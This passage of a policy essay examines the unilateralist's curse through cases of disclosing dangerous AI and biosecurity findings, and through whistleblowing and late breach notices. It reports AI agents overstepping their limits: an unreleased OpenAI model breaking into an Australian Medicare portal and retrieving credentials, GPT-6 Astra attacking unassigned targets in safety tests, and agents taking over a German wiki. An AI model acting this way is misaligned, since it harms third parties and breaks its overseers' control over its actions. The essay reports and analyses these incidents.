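The restraint ended soon afterwards, when Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues announced in *OpenGPT-2* that they had replicated the largest version of GPT-2 at Brown University and were making the weights public. Two master's students with no experience of language models had done the work with about $50,000 of cloud computing. The group argued that an "overwhelming number" of interested parties could do the same, and that models of this kind were the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. OpenAI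 had been withholding its model for six months by the time of the release, and Gokaslan pointed out in an interview with Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often delay publication by only a month or so.

The students had tried several times, without success, to reach GPT-2's creators with technical questions. A conversation might not have changed the students' minds, since OpenAI's staff had failed to persuade Leahy. But the two cases suggest how much an informal norm can depend on who happens to talk to whom.

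OpenAI released the largest version of GPT-2 in November 2019. It acknowledged that other groups had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but this was a test, not an observed case of misuse. OpenAI conceded that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

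OpenAI learned much more from GPT-3, the next model, because customers used it on OpenAI's own servers. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and users acting out racist fantasies. It had also limited how much text GPT-3 would write, on the theory that propagandists would want long articles, but found that this made little difference to how often people broke the rules.

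OpenAI, the holder with the most information, had therefore misjudged both the kind and the amount of harm to expect. It could correct this mistake for GPT-3 because it could see how people used the model. It had no way to see how people used downloaded copies of GPT-2, so the finding of "no strong evidence of misuse" is weaker than it sounds.

By 2024, training a model similar to GPT-2 cost around $20, according to Willison (2024) in *GPT-2 five years later*. Willison was discussing an essay by Jack Clark, who worked at OpenAI in 2019. Clark compared OpenAI's decision about releasing GPT-2 to trading in financial markets, where someone can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of getting the timing right.

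GPT-2 was clearly a unilateralist situation, and the holders who viewed release most favourably settled the matter for everyone. Whether it was a case of the curse depends on whether release did harm, and nobody has shown that it did. If the true value of release (V*) was positive, the students at Brown corrected excessive caution. Rediscovery explains the outcome at least as well, because a model that two beginners can copy for $50,000 would not have stayed private for long. Commercial motives explain less, because although OpenAI may have benefited from the publicity, it eventually gave the model away.

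### The toxic-molecule paper

*Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a set of slides by Ekins, traces the second case to a conference organised by the Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The conference considered how someone might misuse AI that designs drugs. Ekins's company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, had such software, and its researchers tested on a computer how it could be misused.

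In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, a short commentary in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Urbina, Lentzos, Invernizzi and Ekins (2022) described how drug-discovery software generated tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons. The researchers synthesized none of them. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review of AI in drug design, they meant the commentary as a warning and withheld the operational detail.

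They wanted others to act on the warning. Lentzos, who studies security at King's College London, said in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that the work could be a "springboard for policy development". Hendrix writes in Tech Policy Press that the paper's proposals include more ethics training for science and computing students, and a code of conduct under which companies would train their staff and secure their technology.

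Many others could have made the same discovery. In the blog entry *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Hasnain quotes the authors describing themselves as one very small company among "many hundreds" that use such software. They asked how many of those companies had even considered the possibility of misuse.

The answer affects how much weight the authors should have given to the other companies' silence. Suppose there are 300 such companies, and the authors have a signal in favour of publication that is 75% accurate. The chance that publication is good falls to 72% if each of the other companies has a one in a thousand chance of having made the discovery and kept quiet as a naive holder, and to 40% if that chance is one in a hundred. The authors could hardly have known which figure was more accurate. Their question suggests that they thought most companies had never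 considered the matter, which would make it reasonable to trust their own judgement.

Some critics thought the paper exaggerated the danger. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. If he is right, a list of new candidates adds little to what a poisoner could already look up.

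*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* takes the work more seriously but draws a narrow conclusion from it. The experiment showed how easily someone could use drug-design software for harm, but not that any of the new molecules was toxic, because nobody made or tested them.

Both can be right, and the paper may still have been risky to publish. Its main hazard was that it drew attention to a use of ordinary software that most people in the industry had apparently overlooked. Withholding the molecules could not prevent this, because the warning was useful only if people noticed it.

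The unilateralist's curse explains this case poorly. There is no sign that any other company had considered publishing the finding and refrained, and the four authors did not decide entirely alone, since the journal's editors and reviewers could have rejected the paper. A commercial motive is possible, as two of the authors worked for the company and a small firm may welcome attention, but showing that its software can design poisons would be an odd way to promote it. A better explanation is that the authors thought others could easily repeat the experiment, which made a warning more urgent. None of these accounts describes anyone trying to misuse the paper, but a person who did so would be unlikely to disclose it.

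### Redesigned toxins and DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen orders for anything dangerous. In 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins could help a customer get a harmful order past this software, a flaw that could be fixed.

The team told the affected companies privately before publishing, which gave the software's makers time to update it. This is coordinated disclosure, done almost as it is in computer security. The researchers knew whom to warn because the industry is small and already organised. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium represents many DNA manufacturers.

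Any company that received the warning could have leaked it, but a leak would have exposed a weakness in the company's own product, so each had good reason to keep quiet until it had repaired its software. The arrangement probably worked partly because the companies' private interest matched the public interest.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues went on to test four of the updated programs against another method of evasion in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026). Two performed well without changes, and upgraded versions of the other two outperformed the originals. The study's team included employees of DNA manufacturers and screening companies, so some of the people who learned of the weaknesses could fix them directly.

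A separate laboratory study, using harmless proteins, also suggested that the original danger may be smaller than it first seemed. Today's design tools may not be good enough to produce a protein that evades the updated software and still works. Wittmann and colleagues still expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the design tools improve, and they want the industry to develop better methods before that happens.

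The 2026 paper was also released only in part. Anyone can read its methods and conclusions, but the team judged the underlying data to be a potential information hazard and did not post them. Researchers who want the data have to apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an organisation in Geneva, so a body other than the authors decides who gets access. Outsiders cannot check the results without that organisation's permission.

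The design tools were widely available, so other researchers or an attacker could presumably have found the same weakness, which was a reason to warn the companies quickly. The unilateralist's curse had no visible effect, because nobody is known to have published before the companies were ready and there was little public disagreement about the plan. Commercial motives helped keep the weakness secret.

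### Publishing research and giving access to a model

In the biological and chemical cases, the researchers published a finding but withheld details that might help an attacker. The developer of an AI model also has to decide, separately, who may use the model. OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 months before it released the full model, and later sold access to GPT-3 without releasing the weights.

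EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy helped to found, planned to build a model like GPT-3 and give it away. It estimated that more than 99% of the harm from GPT-3 was done as soon as OpenAI's paper appeared, because the paper revealed that a simple method would work if someone spent enough money on it. Several well-funded organisations were already following suit. EleutherAI therefore argued that withholding another such model would protect nobody, while releasing it would let researchers with small budgets study its safety.

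The estimate depends on who does the harm. EleutherAI assumed that the most dangerous 1% of actors would cause over 99% of the damage, and that they could afford to build their own models. Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone" implies instead that a release most helps people who could use a model but could not make one. OpenAI's experience with GPT-3, which people used to promote dubious medicines, shows that there are a fair number of such people, but not how much damage they do compared with a hostile government.

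EleutherAI was confident about releasing a model of GPT-3's size because GPT-3 had already been in use without a catastrophe. Despite its commitment to openness, it said it would not release a model of unprecedented size, because no one could know what such a model might do.

A developer can revoke access to a hosted model more easily than it can withdraw a publication, so mistakenly granting access does less harm, provided that the developer notices the mistake. Hosting a model does not remove the curse, because an attacker needs only one company to grant access, even if four others refuse.

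### Restricted access to cyber-capable models

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model Xiao and colleagues used to turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks. The restriction gave defenders a chance to use the model before most attackers could. Anthropic and its partners still published some results, so people without access knew roughly what the model could do.

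Anthropic could restrict its own model but could not prevent other models from gaining similar capabilities. The jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April involved two closed models, and limits on one did not restrict the other. Epoch AI reported that by October GLM-5.3 could also use published fixes to attack Firefox. The tests were not identical, so they don't show that GLM-5.3 was as capable as Mythos Preview, but they do suggest that the restriction gave defenders about half a year on this one task.

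Z.ai let anyone download GLM-5.3, while Anthropic could still decide customer by customer who got access to Mythos Preview.

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general sale but limited its cyber abilities. *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, named it as OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber risk under the company's own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would have the full functions. OpenAI planned to widen access and relax the safeguards gradually. It had staged the release of GPT-2 differently, by releasing successively larger models.

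Such limits work only as well as the filters and access lists that enforce them. The Next Web described tests in which AISI ran an early version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of the simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment without being asked. The public model still has this ability, and a thief who copied the weights would have full use of it.

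Commercial motives are harder to rule out here than in the other cases. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models, so they would keep their weights private anyway. Turning away paying customers is better evidence of caution because it costs money, though it may also protect a company from lawsuits and bad publicity. Z.ai may have published its weights to attract users, or because it thought open models help defenders more than attackers, or without giving cyber attacks much thought.

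Only the second of these would be a sincere estimate of V*, and if that estimate was too high, the curse would be a good explanation. For now, rediscovery is the safer explanation of how the capability spread from one developer to the next.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could have released it | Main disagreement | Who decided in the end | What followed | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
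| GPT-2 | OpenAI and more than five other groups | Whether delay would prevent misuse | Two students and their colleagues at Brown | No strong evidence of misuse by November 2019 | Easy rediscovery, with a real disagreement about V* |
| Toxic molecules | Perhaps hundreds of companies, most of them unaware | Whether the danger was realistic | The four authors and a journal | Public debate and proposals for a code of conduct | Warning about a risk that others had overlooked |
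| Redesigned toxins | The research team, the companies it warned and anyone who found the weakness independently | Little in public | The research team, with an outside body controlling the later data | The companies improved their software | Coordinated disclosure to people who could make repairs |
| Cyber-capable models | A few leading developers, then an open-weight developer | How widely to give access | Each developer for its own model | A downloadable model could do some of the same work within months | Rediscovery, with commercial motives on all sides |

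None of the four cases fully fits the curse. GPT-2 comes closest, since several parties knew about the same capability, some deliberately held back, and one group went ahead with a release. But the curse also requires the release to have been harmful. The cyber case may fit better if attackers make serious use of open-weight models, though someone would still have to show that the attackers could not have done the same damage without them.

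The toxin case went most smoothly, and it had advantages the other cases lacked. The researchers could identify the defenders, who could act within months and wanted the secret kept.

### The cases nobody hears about

These four cases are also a biased sample, because all of them became known through somebody announcing at least part of the finding. If a laboratory discovers something dangerous and keeps it secret, no one outside can add it to the table.

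This makes secrecy look less effective than it is. Suppose that 100 findings are each worth −1. If each finding has five naive holders, about 58 get out. If each has only one, about 16 do. In both cases, the public sees only the findings that got out, and may conclude that withholding never works. To estimate how often it works, an observer would also need to count the roughly 42 findings that stayed private in the first case, or the 84 in the second.

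Harmful secrecy can be just as hard to see. A researcher who abandons a useful project because it seems too dangerous to publish leaves little for historians to find.

Researchers can rarely measure how much harm withholding prevented, even in a well-documented case. OpenAI's delay with GPT-2 may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been dangerous, or criminals may have used it without anyone noticing. All three would have produced much the same public record by November 2019. Telling them apart would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

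A lack of visible harm is also weak evidence when there are so few cases. If publishing the full GPT-2, the toxic-molecule paper and the work on redesigned toxins had each carried an independent 30% chance of serious harm, there would still have been about a 34% chance that none of them caused it. Three publications without visible harm therefore can't rule out a 30% risk, which would be a strong reason not to publish most papers.

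Better evidence would have to come from decisions recorded before anyone knew their outcomes. The date-stamped private papers that Wasil and colleagues propose could provide some of it, if laboratories recorded their estimates of V* and their reasons for withholding, then released the papers years later. Researchers could then count the findings that stayed secret and compare what the laboratories had feared with what happened when someone else published.

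## The objection that these remedies suppress legitimate dissent

A stricter threshold, a majority vote and a review board all make it harder for one person to reveal something that colleagues want to keep quiet, and sometimes that person is right. An employee who thinks the public should know about a danger, when all their colleagues prefer silence, is in much the same position as the fifth laboratory with its training technique. The remedies would make both hesitate, and provide no way to tell a reckless publisher from a whistleblower.

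Bostrom and colleagues raised this objection themselves. They suggest "backtesting" the principle of conformity by asking how the past would have gone if everyone had followed it, and they concede that it might well not have gone better. Much of what people now call progress began with mavericks and dissidents who did things that most of their contemporaries disliked and that institutions tried to stop.

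### Ellsberg and Galileo

The 2016 article uses the example of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret government study that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other officials with clearance to read the study presumably thought that leaking it would do more harm than good. Under one of the deference norms, the holder of a finding imagines a vote among everyone who could release it. If Ellsberg had followed this norm, he would have expected to lose the vote and kept the study secret.

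The 2013 version, unlike the 2016 article, also discusses Galileo. Bostrom and colleagues admit that their principle seems to require Galileo to obey the Catholic Church and stop promoting the theory that the Earth moves around the Sun, and they call this embarrassing for their argument. They add in a note that this may not have been a true unilateralist situation, because perhaps few others could have done what Galileo did, and some of the parties may not have cared only about the common good.

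Bostrom and colleagues reply that the record of unilateral action may look better than it was. If successes have been more extreme but less frequent than failures, people will remember the successes. This is a good reason to distrust a list of heroes, but it doesn't show that the failures did more harm than the successes did good. Suppose 100 people act alone, and 90 of them each do harm worth 1. If the other ten each do good worth 5, the net harm is 40. If they each do good worth 20, the net gain is 110. Nine acts in ten were mistakes in both cases, so counting the mistakes can't show whether the acts did more harm than good overall.

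Their next reply is to change who votes. The American public and opponents of the war elsewhere might have voted for release, so if Ellsberg had imagined a vote that included them, he could have leaked the study and still obeyed the principle. But he would have had to choose whom to count and guess how they would vote on documents they had never read. A holder who is keen to publish can usually think of some group that would agree, so the principle can't restrain the holder's personal judgement, as it is supposed to, if the holder picks the voters. Someone else would have to choose them beforehand, and nobody could have done this for Ellsberg without knowing what he had.

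### When people already conform too much

Bostrom and colleagues also argue that the curse could be real even if acting alone has benefited humanity overall. Scholars in the past may have deferred far too much to authority, for reasons unrelated to the curse. The curse would then have partly offset that deference and brought the amount of unilateral action closer to the ideal.

This reply defends the theory but weakens the case for the remedy, because wherever people still conform too much, removing the curse leaves that error with nothing to offset it. Suppose that fear of punishment keeps each of the five laboratories silent unless its estimate of V* is above 1, and that findings worth −1 and +1 are equally common. The table shows what happens if the laboratories then add the threshold of 1.13, which would have been right for laboratories without that fear.

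| Behaviour of the five laboratories | Finding worth −1 released | Finding worth +1 withheld | Average result per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, with no fear | 57.8% | 0.01% | +0.21 |
| Afraid, with no correction for the curse | 10.9% | 3.1% | +0.43 |
| Afraid, and also correcting for the curse | 0.4% | 50.1% | +0.25 |

A group that knew every true value would average +0.5. Fear alone happens to bring the laboratories fairly close to that average. Adding the correction then undoes most of the benefit, because it keeps half of the good findings private.

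In the 2013 version, Bostrom and colleagues liken correcting only one of the two biases to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other. They would prefer to remove both at once, if anyone knew how. They also consider whether the good record was luck. People who pressed ahead with science over the centuries were in effect all making the same large bet on innovation, and a single bet can succeed even when it is unwise. If luck explains the record, people should adopt the principle, but if an opposing bias explains it, they should first find out whether that bias still exists.

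Bostrom and colleagues think the bias may have largely disappeared from science, which now rewards originality. That seems right for a researcher who wants to post an impressive training method, since publication brings credit, but not for an employee who wants to report that a product is dangerous and may lose a job, shares and friends for doing so. The principle of conformity therefore suits the researcher better than the employee, even if both work for the same laboratory.

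### The case for leaving the curse alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a LessWrong post, treats the concession about history as decisive. It lists pressures that still hold people back. One is the reflex to agree with a group, which the psychologist Solomon Asch demonstrated in experiments where people went along with plainly wrong answers. Others are loyalty to friends, punishments ranging from execution to a missed promotion, and the difficulty of finding a better way to do anything. The post argues that a general principle of conformity would add another obstacle to progress, and that people who want to prevent something should have to name the specific harm they fear.

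Some of the post's examples of beneficial unilateralists support this objection better than others. Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery, opposed regimes that did not share their aims, so the model of the curse doesn't apply to them. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who judged a warning of American missiles to be false in 1983, stopped something from happening, which is closer to a unilateral veto. Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands before delivering babies, fits best because the doctors who rejected his advice also wanted their patients to live.

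According to the post, sharing weapons technology does call for particular caution, but people already understand those dangers, and altruists acting alone are at most a minor factor. This is hard to reconcile with the decisions about AI findings. Connor Leahy and the students at Brown University were not trying to arm anyone, and well-meaning researchers disagreed about whether there was any danger.

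Readers of the post answered that some modern harms are irreversible. One said that if the inventor of the machine gun had not built it, somebody else would have soon afterward, so the decision mainly affected timing. An invention that could end human history would be different because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. Another reader objected that every age has thought itself exceptional. That is a fair warning against overconfidence, but people in earlier ages did not have weapons that could kill most of humanity.

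A third question from the comments, whether unilateral action causes more irreversible harm than it prevents, is harder to answer. Someone who posts model weights is acting alone, but so is someone who warns the public that a company is about to post them. A mistaken warning does some damage to the company's reputation. Other people can investigate and correct the mistake, but nobody can recall the weights once they are posted. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to be cautious about releasing the means of doing harm, and if anything a reason to make warnings easier.

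### Who benefits when a group holds together

The 2013 version contains a second objection, which is not in the 2016 article. A principle that helps a group's members act together will help groups that are already powerful, including ones that the rest of society would prefer divided. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a criminal cartel that any mafia boss could destroy by withdrawing. The cartel soon collapses if each boss leaves as soon as that seems best to him, but it survives if the bosses defer to one another, perhaps even believing that they are serving the common good.

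Conjecture treated it as a problem that 30 employees who are each 95% reliable have only a 21% chance of keeping all its secrets. The calculation is the same whether the secret is a recipe for a weapon or a failed safety test. But if the company is concealing a danger, the 79% chance of a leak protects the public. A norm of deference that raised each employee's chance of keeping the secret to 99% would cut the chance of a leak to 26%.

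Powerful people can also cite the curse selectively. Davis (2020), in *The heckler's veto is also subject to the unilateralist's curse*, points out that someone who can block a post on behalf of a whole group is as exposed to individual error as someone who can publish one. But the person who invokes the curse is usually trying to stop a publication. To be consistent, an organisation that uses it to discourage leaks should apply the same suspicion to any manager who can suppress a report on their own.

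### What agreement among laboratories is worth

The corrections for the curse treat the silence of others who have the same information as evidence that they considered release and thought it harmful. That inference is reasonable only if they were thinking about the public. A reader of the LessWrong post notes that most of the officials who chose not to leak the Pentagon Papers had taken part in the conduct that the papers exposed. Their silence was therefore weak evidence that a leak would harm the public.

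AI laboratories can be in a similar position. Suppose all five laboratories learn that a safety test they rely on doesn't work, and that disclosing this would embarrass them and delay their products. One laboratory has a 75% signal in favour of disclosure, and the other four are silent. If those four had equally good evidence and cared only about the public, the chance that disclosure is good would be under 4%, as in the earlier example. If each of them has a 90% chance of staying silent for commercial reasons whatever it thinks, the chance is 71%, because their silence is then only weak evidence against disclosure.

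The same applies to colleagues within a company. An employee whose 75% reliable evidence supports disclosure would have about one chance in a billion of being right if 20 colleagues with equally good evidence and no personal stake stayed silent. If each colleague had a 90% chance of keeping quiet to protect their job or shares, the employee's chance of being right would be 51%. An employee who has read about the unilateralist's curse and counts 20 silent colleagues as 20 independent opinions would therefore greatly underestimate the chance that disclosure is right.

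Even sincere agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems. Another reader of the post imagines that 90% of a population takes its opinion from one guru, while the other 10% follow a variety of teachers and all conclude that the guru is wrong. Suppose there are 100 people, the guru is right 70% of the time, and each of the ten dissenters is independently right 60% of the time. If both answers started out equally likely, the odds are about 25 to one that the dissenters are right, yet they would lose a vote by 90 to ten. Agreement among laboratories that all trust the same benchmark can be weak evidence for the same reason.

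People who hold the information and have a stake in its release can also agree too readily that it is safe to release. When every laboratory stands to profit from a product, their unanimous vote for it is no more reliable than their shared silence about its faults.

### When the disputed action is speech

Bostrom and colleagues might answer that people who "comply in action, defy in thought" remain free to disagree. One reader of the LessWrong post offers a similar rule, "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", arguing that a group needs members who form their own views before it pools them.

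Either rule works well when dissenters can comply with a decision and still argue against it. A country that loses a vote on cooling the planet can ground its aircraft and keep arguing for the plan. But when the disputed action is disclosing information, a dissenter who complies cannot make their case in public. They can't persuade outsiders who don't know there is anything to discuss, and the group is less likely to discover that it was wrong.

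Contracts can silence dissenters more thoroughly than norms can. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The terms also forbade them to mention that the agreement existed. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised, and the company dropped the clause and released most former employees from it. The company said it had never taken back anyone's shares. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether former employees were silent because they were satisfied or because they had signed the agreement.

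In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked AI companies not to forbid criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also asked companies not to punish employees who went public after other methods had failed. The signatories accepted that employees should protect trade secrets. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were insufficient because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI broke no law.

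Since then, OpenAI has begun letting any employee flag misbehaviour by its models for review, and lawmakers have extended some legal protections. How far companies still use restrictive contracts is disputed. The bill that became the main federal proposal was introduced in 2025. A release from Chuck Grassley's office at the time, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, stated as fact that such agreements deterred employees from disclosing information to the government. A later release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, refers to the companies' "alleged use" of them.

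### OpenAI's late notice to Australia

A company can also keep a danger secret without any such contract. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked it to research spending on medicines. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI has found no sign that it reached anyone's medical records.

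Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to that email. Altman had met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September, and HotNews.ro's *Ironia OpenAI*, which draws on the Guardian's reporting, says that OpenAI faced criticism for not raising the breach at that meeting.

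OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Accuracy is a respectable reason to wait, but the notice was still inaccurate. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. By late September it was saying that the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

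This case shows how the remedies could go wrong, although it was not an instance of the unilateralist's curse, since nobody besides OpenAI is known to have had the finding. An employee who wanted to warn Australia in August would have seen no colleague doing so, and under a naive reading of the curse, that would have been evidence against a warning. If the people who had the finding had voted on whether to disclose it, only OpenAI staff would have voted. Yet it is hard to see how a private message to the agency could have done harm, because the agency needed to know about the weakness to repair it.

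The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI also reported incidents months after they happened. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* describes a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it until Reuters reported it. OpenAI then explained that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already made public. That may be a good reason, but nobody outside the company could assess it while the episode was secret.

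### What whistleblower law protects

Employees who break such a silence have some legal protection, depending on where they work, what they report and whom they tell. The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would bar employers from punishing people who report AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations. It counts failing to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety as a violation. This would address the "Right to Warn" letter's complaint that the most serious risks may be legal. Twenty-two organisations have backed the bill, but as of June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* showed no progress since the bill's referral to a committee in May 2025.

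California has gone further with its law on reporting critical incidents, which also protects some employees of large AI developers. A developer may not prevent them from telling the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or punish them for doing so. But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, and it does not cover disclosures to journalists. An engineer who discovers a problem in another team's work by chance may have to rely on more general laws.

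The European Union's Whistleblower Directive covers many more people, including contractors and former employees, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can report to the company or directly to a public authority. They can usually go public with legal protection if they have reported to an authority and it has not taken appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. They can go public immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent or manifest danger. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove it had a legitimate reason.

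The directive still protects reports of breaches, so someone who reveals a danger that no rule addresses may have no protection under it. None of these laws settles whether a disclosure is wise, because legal protection does not depend on whether the person disclosing is right about V*.

### Separating the warning from the instructions

Much of the conflict between preventing the curse and protecting dissent would disappear if holders of a dangerous finding separated the evidence that a danger exists from the information someone would need to cause it. For example, a holder could warn the public that an AI agent broke into a government portal without revealing the commands it sent to the server, which others could use to repeat the attack, at least until the agency has closed the gap.

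Releasing a warning can have a different value from releasing instructions. Suppose five laboratories each hold a warning whose release is worth +1 and instructions whose release is worth −1. If they apply the threshold of 1.13 only to the instructions, the instructions get out just 8% of the time, and the public almost certainly receives the warning. If they also apply the threshold to the warning, and fear punishment as much as in the earlier table, half of such warnings stay private. The principle of conformity should therefore restrict instructions much more than warnings.

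Ellsberg gave the Pentagon Papers to members of Congress before he gave them to newspapers, and he withheld the volumes on diplomatic negotiations from the press because he feared disrupting peace talks. He eventually acted alone, but only after trying people who could have used the information without publishing it.

Confidential disclosure to a regulator lets the holder of a finding share both the warning and the evidence, so that someone independent can check one against the other. But the regulator has to be ready to receive them. The Medicare email sat unnoticed for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. A regulator can also have its own reasons for wanting silence. Information Age describes messages in which government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before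 they were ready, and the public saw these messages only because a senator asked for them.

Time limits can stop a confidential report from disappearing, as they do for software flaws. OpenAI set its own deadlines in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it published six days after the email to Services Australia. Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents* reports that the company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need minor investigation within twelve. OpenAI set no timetable for complex cases, including those that may require it to notify anyone outside the company. For a case that affects a third party, it promises only an initial notice "as soon as possible".

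So the framework sets the most definite deadlines for the simplest cases, and none for cases like the Medicare breach, where outsiders had the strongest claim to know. Investigating a serious case properly may well take more than twelve days, but telling the affected party that something has happened need not take that long. A better rule would set a short deadline for a private warning and a longer one for a public account. The instructions would not need a deadline, since for some findings they never become safe to publish.

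Anyone who wants to withhold a warning should also have to give reasons, whereas for instructions, the person who wants to publish should explain why the benefit justifies the risk. A company that delays a warning could record at the time what harm it expects from disclosure, who would suffer it and when it will reconsider, then give the record to a regulator. OpenAI's explanation for its silence about the German wiki would be more convincing if an outsider had received it before Reuters published the story. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches, and the Australian government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027, so such rules are at least politically possible.

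### When a warning reveals the method

The separation fails when an attacker mostly needs to learn that something is possible. If the five laboratories warned that a cheap new training technique makes models far easier to misuse, their competitors would know that such a technique exists and roughly what to look for, even without a description of it. The toxic-molecule paper carried the same risk, even though its authors withheld the details.

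A simple calculation shows when a warning does more harm than good. Let w be the benefit of people knowing about the danger, and let q be the increase in the chance that somebody works out the method because of the warning. If V* is the value of the method becoming public, the warning is worth

w + q × V*.

If w is +0.3 and V* is −3, a warning is worth +0.15 when it makes discovery 5 percentage points more likely, and −0.15 when it makes discovery 15 points more likely. Holders can sincerely disagree about q, so the decision to warn can also become a unilateralist situation, in which the holder with the lowest estimate of q is likely to speak first.

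A vaguer warning reduces q but is harder to believe. Katy Gallagher, the Australian minister responsible for government services, said that the inbox that received OpenAI's email also received hoaxes. The agency's staff could confirm the breach within days because OpenAI had told them which service to examine and what the model had done there. A message warning only that a government website had a serious weakness would have been safer if it leaked, but the staff might well have ignored it.

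A dissenter inside a laboratory faces the same difficulty with higher stakes. The company can deny an unsupported claim that it has built something dangerous, but proving the claim may show competitors how to build it. A regulator with the expertise to examine the proof in private can resolve this if it is independent of the company. Ellsberg could not have relied on one, because his evidence discredited the government that would have judged it. If the Pentagon Papers had contained a weapon design that he could not separate from the rest, he would have had no good way to warn anyone.
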